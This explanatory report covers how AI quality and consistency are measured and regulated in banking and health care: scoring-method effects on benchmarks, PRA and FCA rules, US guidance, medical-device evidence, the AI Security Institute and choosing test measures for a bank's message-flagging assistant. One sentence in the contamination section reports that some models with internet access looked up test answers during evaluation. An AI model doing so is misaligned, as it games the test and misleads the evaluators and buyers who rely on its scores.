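# Common standards for AI quality and consistency in regulated sectors, and the role of the AI Security Institute

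## What AI quality and consistency mean, and who sets standards for them

Banks, hospitals, insurers and other regulated organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort messages, read scans, draft letters and support decisions about people. They have to show that the AI does its job well enough (quality) and does it the same way from one day to the next (consistency). Most uses of AI have no agreed measure of either, whereas for a boiler or a kettle a firm can point to a published standard and a test report. Standards bodies, regulators and government institutes in the UK, the EU and the US are each working on part of the problem.

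Few regulated firms build their AI from scratch. They buy access to a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and adapt it to their own work. Two banks might buy the same model for an assistant that flags customers' messages showing signs of financial difficulty, so that staff can get in touch. If each bank writes its own test, one might accept the model and the other reject it without either making an obvious mistake. Their regulator has no common standard for deciding which bank is right.

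### How one model gets two scores

A model's score on a real test can depend heavily on the scoring method. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of tests of cybersecurity knowledge, scored the same models on the same multiple-choice test in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The first method reads those probabilities and takes the most likely option as the model's answer. The second scores a reply that the model writes. Gemma-4 got 86.6% with the first method and 45.7% with the second, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% and 85.9%. A bank choosing between the two models by score would therefore buy Gemma-4 if it used the first method and Qwen3.6 if it used the second.

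A low score on written replies can also mean that the scoring program failed to find a correct answer, so written replies are not necessarily the fairer test, even though the bank's assistant will have to write them. In another test covered by the same audit, the program reads only the last line of the reply. The researchers kept the scoring program the same but changed how they put the questions (plainly, with four worked examples, or with a request to reason step by step). Across ten models, this moved scores by a median of 7 percentage points and by as much as 40. A bank may also be unable to choose between the two methods. The audit has no probability-based scores for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 because the interfaces the researchers used do not expose the probabilities.

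A scoring method that doesn't suit a model can reduce its score to the level of guessing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, with four scoring set-ups on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. One set-up put the question in the model's chat format and read the probability of each answer letter at the first position of the reply. The model scored 21.10%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The score was low because the answer was not at that position, not because the model lacked the knowledge. The paper also found no fixed correction for converting scores between set-ups, because the size of the effect depends on the model.

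Judgements about harm vary in the same way. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied different published scoring rules to the same model responses and got materially different estimates of how safe the models were. Their results differed least on test questions limited to specific requests with checkable answers, and almost twice as much on a set chosen for toxic wording. The two banks face a similar problem because "shows financial difficulty" is a loose description. Unless they first agree which messages count, better statistics will not make their verdicts match.

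### Quality and consistency can come apart

Quality means how well an AI system does what a stated use requires, judged on named properties such as accuracy (how often it is right) and robustness (how well it copes with untidy or unusual inputs). The use must be stated because a model that sorts messages well may write poor replies to them. Consistency means how far a system gives the same or equivalent results across repeated runs, reworded inputs and successive versions.

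A system can be consistent and still perform badly. If the bank's assistant never flagged customers who mentioned gambling losses, however they worded the message and however many times the bank ran it, the assistant would be consistent but would miss some of the customers the bank most needs to find.

It is harder to notice when an assistant meets its quality target but answers inconsistently. Suppose the bank tests the assistant on the same 1,000 messages from customers in difficulty on Monday and Tuesday, and it catches 950 each day. If the bank's target is 95%, the assistant passes both times. But if the 50 customers it missed on Monday are all different from the 50 it missed on Tuesday, then 100 customers got different answers on the two days, which the average doesn't show. A customer who complains will want to know why the bank overlooked their message, and the bank may find that the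 assistant flags it on a second run.

Rewording a question can be enough to change a model's answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models each multiple-choice question in six wordings, the original and five paraphrases, and counted how many different answers each model gave. Answers varied more on two sets of questions that often require several steps of inference. The count measures consistency but not quality, because it does not show whether any of the answers was correct. The variation also casts doubt on ordinary test scores, since part of a score may reflect the wording that the test's writers happened to choose.

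### Models and systems, benchmarks and standards

The two banks bought the same model but will run different AI systems. An AI system is a model together with the instructions, data, software and human checks around it in a particular use. One bank may tell the model to flag any doubtful message, and have staff read everything it flags. The other may tell it to flag only clear cases, and send an automatic letter in response. The second system misses more people, and nobody checks its flags for errors. Testing the model alone can show that it is unfit for either bank, but not that either bank's assistant is fit.

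The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the market in independent checks on AI, lists the information an outside checker needs. This includes the algorithm and its parameters, the limits of what the system is for, its inputs and outputs, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the paperwork on who manages it. A bank holds much of this information itself, but the model's developer holds the parameters and usually the training data.

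Benchmarks and standards are different things, though people also use the words interchangeably. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Anyone can publish one, and MMLU became common because researchers adopted it. A technical standard is a document that sets common definitions, methods or requirements, and that a recognised body has agreed, usually after long negotiation among experts and interested parties. A standard could name a benchmark, fix how testers must run it and state what result is enough. Without a standard, whoever runs the test decides all of that, which is how Gemma-4 got two scores 41 points apart.

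### From standard to accreditation

Someone who buys an electric kettle does not need to test it for shocks, because several organisations have divided that work between them. The international series of standards for household appliance safety, IEC 60335, has a part for appliances that heat liquids, which sets the tests and the limits a product must meet. A laboratory runs those tests on a sample and reports the results. A certification body can then examine the evidence and state in writing that the kettle meets the standard, though in Britain this step is voluntary and many makers declare conformity themselves. Finally, an accreditation body, which in the UK is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial. The other steps depend on the standard, because without agreed limits the laboratory could not tell whether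 the kettle had passed.

For AI, the full chain of standard, certification and accreditation exists in one area, management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including leadership, risk management, controls, review and improvement. UKAS has finished a pilot and now takes applications from bodies that want accreditation to certify firms against the standard (*Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence those certifiers need. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification body, announced in November 2025 that it was the first to gain the UKAS accreditation. Certification is useful evidence that a firm manages its AI well, but it does not measure how well a particular system performs, such as how many customers in difficulty a bank's assistant overlooks.

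For the assistant itself, most of the links are weak or absent:

- Standards exist for pieces of the work, such as measuring bias. But the UK government wrote in September 2025 that standards for AI systems and for those who check them were still developing, which left it unclear what either should have to meet.
- Testers choose their own methods, and some choose badly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could lead to harm.
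- Officials left certification of AI products out of the 2025 roadmap, and wrote only that their plans would complement such a scheme "should a regime emerge".
- UKAS can accredit a certifier only against agreed requirements, so this link has to wait for the first.

A market for checking AI has developed anyway. The department's 2024 study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, which involves checking claims about an AI system and reporting the result to those who rely on it. Yet only 44% of the 1,347 business leaders surveyed for the study felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing UK rules.

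The government considered filling the gaps quickly with a quality mark for the methods that checkers use, but held back, for fairly good reasons. Experts have not settled on best practice, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. A certificate also fixes a method at one date, which makes it harder for a checker to improve. Certification is also slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it took six months to a year on average. In the meantime, though, buyers must go on judging checkers by reputation. On balance, the requirements look like the right thing to fix first, because testing, certification and accreditation can be no better than the requirements they start from. They are also the hardest to fix, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a limit that suits one may be useless for another.

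### The bodies involved

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write worldwide standards, and publish those on AI jointly under the label "ISO/IEC". CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, are drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. Some of these may become harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the law. BSI, the UK's national standards body, represents the country in this work and also sells testing and certification.

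In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's closest British counterpart in measurement is the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Its new Centre for AI Measurement aims to make AI assessments more repeatable and comparable, according to the laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*.

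Sector regulators, not these bodies, supervise banks and hospitals. They include the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority for banks, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices. These regulators have legal powers over the firms or products in their field, whether or not AI is involved.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that researches and tests advanced AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records its launch as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. The government built it from an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave it its current name. He told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's remit, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".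 Unequal treatment of customers is among the first things a lender would check for, so this focus limits how useful AISI's tests are to lenders.

AISI's parent department has changed too. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government announced that it was sharing out that department's functions and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's website still carries the old department's name, but the Cabinet Office published the news of AISI's new vice-chair, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI also works with its counterparts abroad through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK coordinates. The network's members include the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, according to UKTN's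 *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*.

AISI is not a regulator, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states explicitly. The report adds that the institute depends on the voluntary cooperation of AI developers, which does not guarantee it access to new models before release. AISI also does not set standards, certify products or accredit anyone. FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models* reports that Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government adviser on AI in finance, has proposed standard tests for the models that banks use. AISI is a candidate to run them. At present, a bank that wants to know whether its AI assistant is good enough has to start with its own regulators' rules.

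## What regulators already require of firms that use AI

The UK has no separate rulebook for AI in banking. A British bank that buys an AI assistant has to apply rules that its regulators wrote for other things, mainly the statistical models that estimate how many borrowers will default. The most detailed set comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It covers how a bank should approve, check and monitor its models, but lets the bank set nearly every number itself.

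### Five principles and no pass mark

SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA invites other banks to consider it. If only one of the two banks with the message-flagging assistant has that permission, only that bank has to put the assistant through the steps described below.

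The first principle is that a firm should know which models it has. The PRA defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into output, and both can be words or numbers. A language model that reads a message and returns a flag seems to fit. If it does, the bank must enter the assistant in an inventory, with its purpose, its limits and the findings of past checks, and rate it for materiality and complexity. The rating determines how rigorously and how often the bank tests the assistant, but the right rating is debatable. The assistant reads messages from every customer, which suggests a high rating. But the PRA also asks firms to weigh the effect on their solvency and financial performance, and overlooking a worried customer is unlikely to make a bank fail, which suggests a lower one.

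Principle 2 puts the board in charge of model risk. Directors set a "model risk appetite", which is how much model risk they will accept. It should include thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors. This appetite is the closest thing to a pass mark in SS1/23, and each board sets its own. The same principle covers models bought from vendors. A bank must satisfy itself that someone has validated the vendor's model to the bank's own standards. It must also validate its own use of the model and keep comparing the model's performance with what actually happens to its customers.

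Under Principle 3, on development, a model needs a clear purpose, data that represent the bank's customers, and tests with stated criteria. Where practicable, the bank should compare it with an alternative model. In a footnote, the PRA gives robustness, stability and accuracy as examples of what a bank might aim for, but it sets no figure for any of them. The PRA also wants documentation detailed enough for an outside expert to replicate the model's results. A bank cannot produce this for a general-purpose model whose training data and parameters it has never seen. For vendor models, the PRA accepts enough detail to validate the bank's own use.

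Principle 4 requires independent validation, in which people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval judge whether it suits its purpose. The bank then monitors the model against the thresholds it chose earlier and validates the model again from time to time.

Principle 5 deals with models that underperform. The main remedy is to adjust the output, for instance by adding a margin to a forecast of loan losses. That works for numerical outputs, but it is harder to see what adjustment would make up for a message that the assistant failed to flag. The bank would probably have to restrict the assistant's use or have staff read a sample of the messages it did not flag.

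The PRA covers consistency only briefly. It regards results that "cannot be easily repeated or reproduced" as a sign of higher model risk, which should lead to more checking. It does not specify how often an assistant may give different answers to the same message.

### Outcomes and named managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, has no AI rules either. Its main tool is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that he would not expect his supervisors to look at an individual model, because "they are not coders". He said a firm should instead know what outcome it designed the product to produce, test whether customers get that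 outcome, and be able to prove that they do. The FCA can inspect the design, the results and the controls, and monitor complaints and cases that reach the ombudsman.

Complaints are a good signal when customers can see that something went wrong. If the assistant fails to flag a customer's message, the customer won't know that it could have been flagged and is unlikely to complain. The FCA would depend almost entirely on the bank's own tests to detect this kind of failure.

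The Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes a senior person accountable for the assistant, because it holds named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business, including the technology they deploy there. Geale told the Treasury Committee that this was why firms were moving cautiously, since "somebody is on the hook". An accountable manager has a strong reason to demand evidence, but the regime gives the manager no way to judge whether catching 85% of customers in difficulty is enough. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expected the FCA to publish examples of good and bad practice by the end of 2026, which may help.

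### The US guidance leaves generative AI out

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance for American banks on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. They also withdrew some older documents, including examination guidance on credit scoring from 1997, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

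The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has much in common with its British equivalent. It covers testing before use, challenge by independent experts, monitoring, and the validation of vendors' products, and it lets banks set their own performance thresholds. But it is a good deal softer. The agencies that issued it expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

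The bigger difference for the message-flagging assistant is in a footnote, where the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. Suppose one American bank uses a generative model that writes "difficulty" or "no difficulty", while another uses an older kind of classifier that returns a probability. The guidance covers only the classifier, even though both systems do the same job and can fail the same customers. SS1/23 makes no such distinction. In the bulletin that accompanied the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

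In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at the systems the April guidance had left out. It calls them "super intelligence", the US administration's new name for AI in general. The framework has sixteen components, from the system's permitted purpose to testing and reporting. Its central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure, however simple or advanced the technology. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

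According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may fit its metrics and thresholds to each use of AI, and may watch for rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The OCC framework sets no enforceable standards for banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

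### Evidence before sale: medical devices

A hospital that buys AI is better placed than a bank, because the maker of a medical device must produce evidence before selling it. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker must meet general requirements for safety and performance, manage the risks, and argue in a clinical evaluation, using trials, published studies or both, that the product works as intended. For the lowest-risk class, the maker declares that it has met these requirements. For higher classes, an independent certifier called an approved body examines the evidence. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) appoints and oversees approved bodies but does not test each product itself. In 2022 the government said it would move much medical software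 into higher classes.

In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, set out what a clinical evaluation of software should establish, without setting any required scores. The maker should show that the output has a recognised link to the patient's condition, that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and that using the output achieves the intended result in the patients concerned.

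The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices itself. The riskiest need direct evidence that they are safe and effective. For most AI devices, the maker only has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This gives the FDA a point of comparison that bank supervisors mostly lack. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence for the earlier device.

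IDx-DR, a new type of device with no equivalent, shows how a pass mark can be set. It reads photographs of the retina and detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In a trial reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before seeing the results, they required the system to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%.

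After authorising IDx-DR, the FDA wrote rules for later products of the same type. Their makers must report the same two measures and how often positive and negative results are right, with a margin of error for each figure. They must also test how much the results vary with the user and the camera. The rules set no pass mark, but they let a buyer compare two such products on the same measures, although the products may have been tested on different patients.

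General-purpose models mostly fall outside these rules, because British and American law both depend on the maker's intended use for the product. A chatbot sold as a general assistant is not a medical device, even when a doctor asks it about a patient. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British GPs in early 2024, and 20% said they used generative AI tools in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those users had asked the tools for possible diagnoses. In 2016 the US Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device, provided the clinician can check the basis for the advice.

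A company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose model is responsible for providing the evidence, not the model's developer. NHS England's 2025 guidance on software that listens to consultations treats products that use generative AI to summarise the conversation as likely medical devices. Some may still fall into the class that manufacturers assess themselves. The measures used for eye screening don't suit these products, because a written summary can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no result.

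### How many firms use AI, and how well they understand it

In the Bank of England and the FCA's joint 2024 survey of financial firms, 75% of the 118 firms that replied were already using AI. Only 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it partly, largely because other companies had built the models. Firms were rating their own understanding, so the real figures could well be worse. Tom Mutton, a Bank official, told the Treasury Committee that firms rated roughly 70% of their uses as low impact.

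The fourth survey in the series is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). By then 86% of firms were using AI, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, though some of the rise since 2024 may come from a different mix of firms replying. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports a finding that matters more to a bank's validators, which is that AI from outside suppliers is now in more than half of the systems firms consider most important. Under SS1/23, firms are expected to test those systems hardest, even though outside suppliers built the AI in them.

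The closest comparison in health care comes from American hospitals. Paige Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Most of those hospitals got models from the company that supplied their electronic patient records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Roughly four in ten were therefore relying on someone else's evidence of accuracy, or on none, which suggests that many hospitals skip local testing when nobody requires it.

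### What happens when every firm sets its own numbers

One result is that banks duplicate each other's work. They "currently internally validate each model individually", according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published in July 2026. If thirty banks buy the same general-purpose model, thirty teams send the developer a questionnaire and test the model for themselves. Some of that work is necessary, because each bank has its own instructions, customers and staff. But thirty banks don't each need to investigate the developer's security, or the model's tendency to change its answer when someone rewords a question. The plan proposes an industry assurance scheme to share the common work. It doesn't estimate what the duplication costs, so the size of the saving is unknown.

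Validators are also struggling to assess AI. In the Bank of England's (2026) summary of roundtables with firms, several participants said the traditional approach to validation could not last in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. Senior heads of model risk at 10 banks and building societies told the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) about gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation of AI. Both sources are accounts of meetings, and Oliver Wyman sells advice on the problem it describes, but their findings are consistent with each other and with the survey.

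Suppliers' evidence is of limited help to a bank comparing AI models, because SS1/23 does not specify which accuracy test developers should run or how they should score it. The choice of method can change the score a great deal, as it did for Gemma-4, so one developer could truthfully report a flattering figure while a rival truthfully reports an unflattering one. American banks have the same difficulty, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods as proprietary.

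Suppose one bank's board decides that its AI assistant must identify 95% of customers in difficulty, and another's settles on 85%. For every 10,000 such customers, the first bank accepts missing 500 and the second 1,500. A supervisor can ask each bank to justify its figure and check that the bank meets it, but nothing in SS1/23 or the Consumer Duty would let the supervisor say that 1,500 is too many.

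The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Jaywing's *The PRA's AI roundtable*, a blog post by a risk consultancy, reports that firms were struggling to put numbers on how much risk they would accept from AI models. If that is right, a rule that lets boards choose their own thresholds has left some boards without any.

### The case for principles, and how far it goes

Most firms do not want regulators to fix this with detailed rules. The UK government found strong support for the current approach, in which regulators specify the outcome and not the technology, over any new regime for AI. Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, both deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to the Chancellor in April 2026 that most participants in the Bank's roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed rules or guidance on AI. The firms' argument deserves an answer, even though they have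 an interest in rules that leave them free to choose, and the customers whose messages go unread took no part in the roundtables.

One argument against prescriptive rules, which Geale put to the Treasury Committee, is that the technology moves so fast that such rules would miss things. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that firms adopting a new technology already know what regulators expect, because the expected outcomes have not changed. The American guidance tends to support their argument, because it is the one that names particular technologies and also the one that left a gap, which the OCC spent part of the year filling.

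The stronger part of the argument is that how good an AI system needs to be depends on its use. A bank that spots struggling customers from both their messages and their missed payments can tolerate overlooking more of those messages than a bank that relies on messages alone. A single pass mark would be too strict for one or too lax for the other, and developers would soon train their models for the test.

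Regulators do set pass marks when conditions suit, however, and some of the banks that come under SS1/23 have had to meet one for decades. Banks use models to estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed only 1% of the time. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which agrees international standards for bank capital, set out how to check those models. A bank counts the days, out of 250 trading days, on which it lost more than the model estimated. An accurate model should produce about two or three such days. Up to four is acceptable, but at ten or more the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and the bank has to hold more capital.

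The test works because every bank predicts the same quantity and finds out the next day whether the model was right. But banks disagree about what the message-flagging assistant should detect, and they may never learn which customers it missed. So the firms are right that a fixed pass mark would be premature, at least for this kind of use.

That does not justify letting every bank measure differently. Suppose two banks test the same assistant on the same 1,000 messages from customers in difficulty. In 600 of them the customer mentions debt outright, and in 400 the customer only hints at it. The assistant catches 570 of the first group and 200 of the second. The bank that counts only the outright mentions reports that the assistant catches 95%, while the bank that counts every message reports 77%. The gap comes from which messages each bank counts, not from the banks' different circumstances,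 and a supervisor who sees only the two percentages cannot work that out from general principles.

Firms seem to want something more definite. The UK government plan that records their support for principles also records their continuing requests for practical explanations of how those principles apply to generative AI, in areas including model risk management and the Consumer Duty. The plan doesn't give the number of firms that asked, or how many disagreed. The FDA's rules for eye-screening software show one way to combine principles with practical detail, since they fix what makers must measure and report but let the acceptable result depend on the product. The FDA could do this because eye screening is one narrow task with an accepted diagnosis to check against. Banking regulators would have to work through the uses of AI one at a time, and for the message-flagging assistant they would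 first have to agree on which customers count as being in difficulty.

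## Choosing measures of quality for a particular use

A bank that wants to use the message-flagging assistant has to choose its own measures of quality, because it cannot wait for regulators to agree on which customers the assistant should catch. Two official guides cover much of this work. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The second is *Best Practice*, from July 2026, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It builds on NIST's draft and is meant for independent testers.

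Both guides cover only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. NIST's draft includes agents but concentrates on what models can do. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University objected that accuracy is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a main objective too.

The Network's guide excludes agents and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, both of which the bank needs to know. The bank is unlikely to find a public benchmark made up of messages like its own customers'. For help with building one, it can turn to NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*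 (2026), which gives a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own objectives, but the bank must still decide whether the result is good enough.

### Start with the decision

The International Network puts the purpose of a test first because every later choice depends on it. Whether the assistant should replace the keyword search that now chooses which messages the support team reads is a better question for the bank than "Is the assistant any good?", which is too vague to test. The specific question makes the keyword search the baseline and shows that the worst error is leaving a struggling customer's message unread.

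If a bank has staff check each flagged customer, a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time. A bank that sends automatic letters to flagged customers would instead send a letter suggesting money troubles to someone who has none. The two banks could reasonably want different results from the same test.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something people can observe fairly directly, such as whether the assistant flags the messages that trained staff would flag. A construct is an abstract quality, such as understanding financial distress. The bank only needs to test a claim about the criterion, which is far easier.

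### Define what to measure

The International Network recommends writing a precise working definition, stating what it leaves out, and measuring any distinct parts separately. For the assistant, the bank might count a message if two trained reviewers independently conclude that the customer is struggling to pay for essentials or will probably miss a payment within three months. It might leave out complaints about fees. It should also report results separately for customers who mention debt outright and customers who only hint at it, because combining the two groups allowed the same assistant to score either 95% or 77%.

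The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists the properties that make up the quality of an AI system, so the bank can use it to check that it has not missed any. European standards bodies adopted the first edition, from 2023, unchanged, as CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) records. A second edition is close to publication, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software engineers, lists it as a final draft.

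The draft text in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* groups the properties under nine headings, including functional suitability, reliability, security and safety. Most come from an older standard for ordinary software. These are some of the properties that the standard's writers added or changed for AI:

| Property | Meaning | What the bank still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Gives correct results as precisely as the use needs | How many struggling customers the assistant may miss |
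| Robustness | Stays correct when circumstances change | Which circumstances to test, such as typing errors, slang or very long messages |
| Transparency | Gives the right people suitable information about the system | What staff should see when the assistant flags a message |
| Intervenability | Lets an operator step in quickly enough to prevent harm | How fast staff must be able to switch the assistant off |
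| Functional adaptability | Learns from data or past results and uses this in later predictions | Whether the assistant may change itself between checks |

The standard does not set thresholds. It defines functional correctness in terms of "the needed degree of precision", which the user has to work out. A note adds that AI systems usually don't give correct results in all circumstances, but it doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable. The standard defines robustness as how well a system stays correct "under any circumstances", which no bank could test. An organisation can therefore address every property on the list and still have an assistant that misses half the customers it should find. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO, 2024), gives guidance on evaluating AI systems with this kind of quality model.

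### Choose or build the test messages

The International Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks. Benchmarks can help the bank narrow down a list of models, but they have two well-known weaknesses.

A benchmark becomes saturated when most good models score close to the maximum, so its scores no longer show which is better. A model advertised as scoring 98% on a saturated test may be no better than a rival that scores 97%.

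The other weakness is contamination. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. Some models with internet access have also looked up the answers during the test. Keeping test items private reduces the risk, and NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Its first three tasks involve images, so it won't help with customer messages yet. A bank can test models on its own customers' messages, which were never public, but it should still check that its contract stops the supplier from training on messages sent for testing.

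The bank's own test set has to resemble the messages the assistant will receive. A set made from whatever messages are to hand may not do so. Customers who later complained, for example, probably write more directly than most. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Exams that ban calculators use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score on such an exam is little evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

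Suppose the bank collects 1,000 messages, and reviewers judge that 100 of them show financial difficulty. If staff want to try out different instructions for the assistant, they need to use other messages. Otherwise they will gradually fit the instructions to the test, which the International Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keep 20–30% for the final test. If the bank split its 1,000 messages that way, the final test would include only 20 to 30 that show financial difficulty, too few for a reliable result. It would do better to keep all 1,000 for the final test and collect more for the adjustments.

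### Check that the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Many published benchmarks offer little evidence that they do. Bean and colleagues, a team with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

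In a second audit, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the scores. They expected two benchmarks that both measure reasoning to rank the models in much the same order, and a benchmark for something else to rank them more differently. They excluded four benchmarks for saturation and four for formatting problems, leaving 48.

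Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not describe different abilities. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" can cover several separate things. Either way, a good score on one bias test gives a buyer only weak evidence of how the model would score on another.

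One of their examples, a widely used bias test called BBQ, should worry any lender that checks for discrimination. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't tell from the passage. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

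The bank can check its own test more simply by looking at which customers later missed payments. If those whose messages the reviewers labelled as showing difficulty missed payments no more often than the others, the reviewers may have been responding to an anxious tone. The bank can also run its keyword search on the test messages. If the search does almost as well as the assistant, the test probably contains too many customers who use the word "debt" and too few who only hint at their problems.

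### Fix the scoring rule

Suppose the bank tries two systems on its 1,000 messages. System A flags 85 of the 100 messages that show difficulty and raises 35 false alarms. System B flags 55 and raises 5 false alarms.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling customers found | 85 | 55 |
| Struggling customers missed | 15 | 45 |
| False alarms | 35 | 5 |
| Other messages correctly left alone | 865 | 895 |
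| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 85% | 55% |
| Precision | 71% | 92% |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that a system gets right. Each system makes 50 errors, so each is 95% accurate, although B misses three times as many struggling customers. Accuracy gives missed customers and false alarms equal weight, but most banks would not consider them equally bad.

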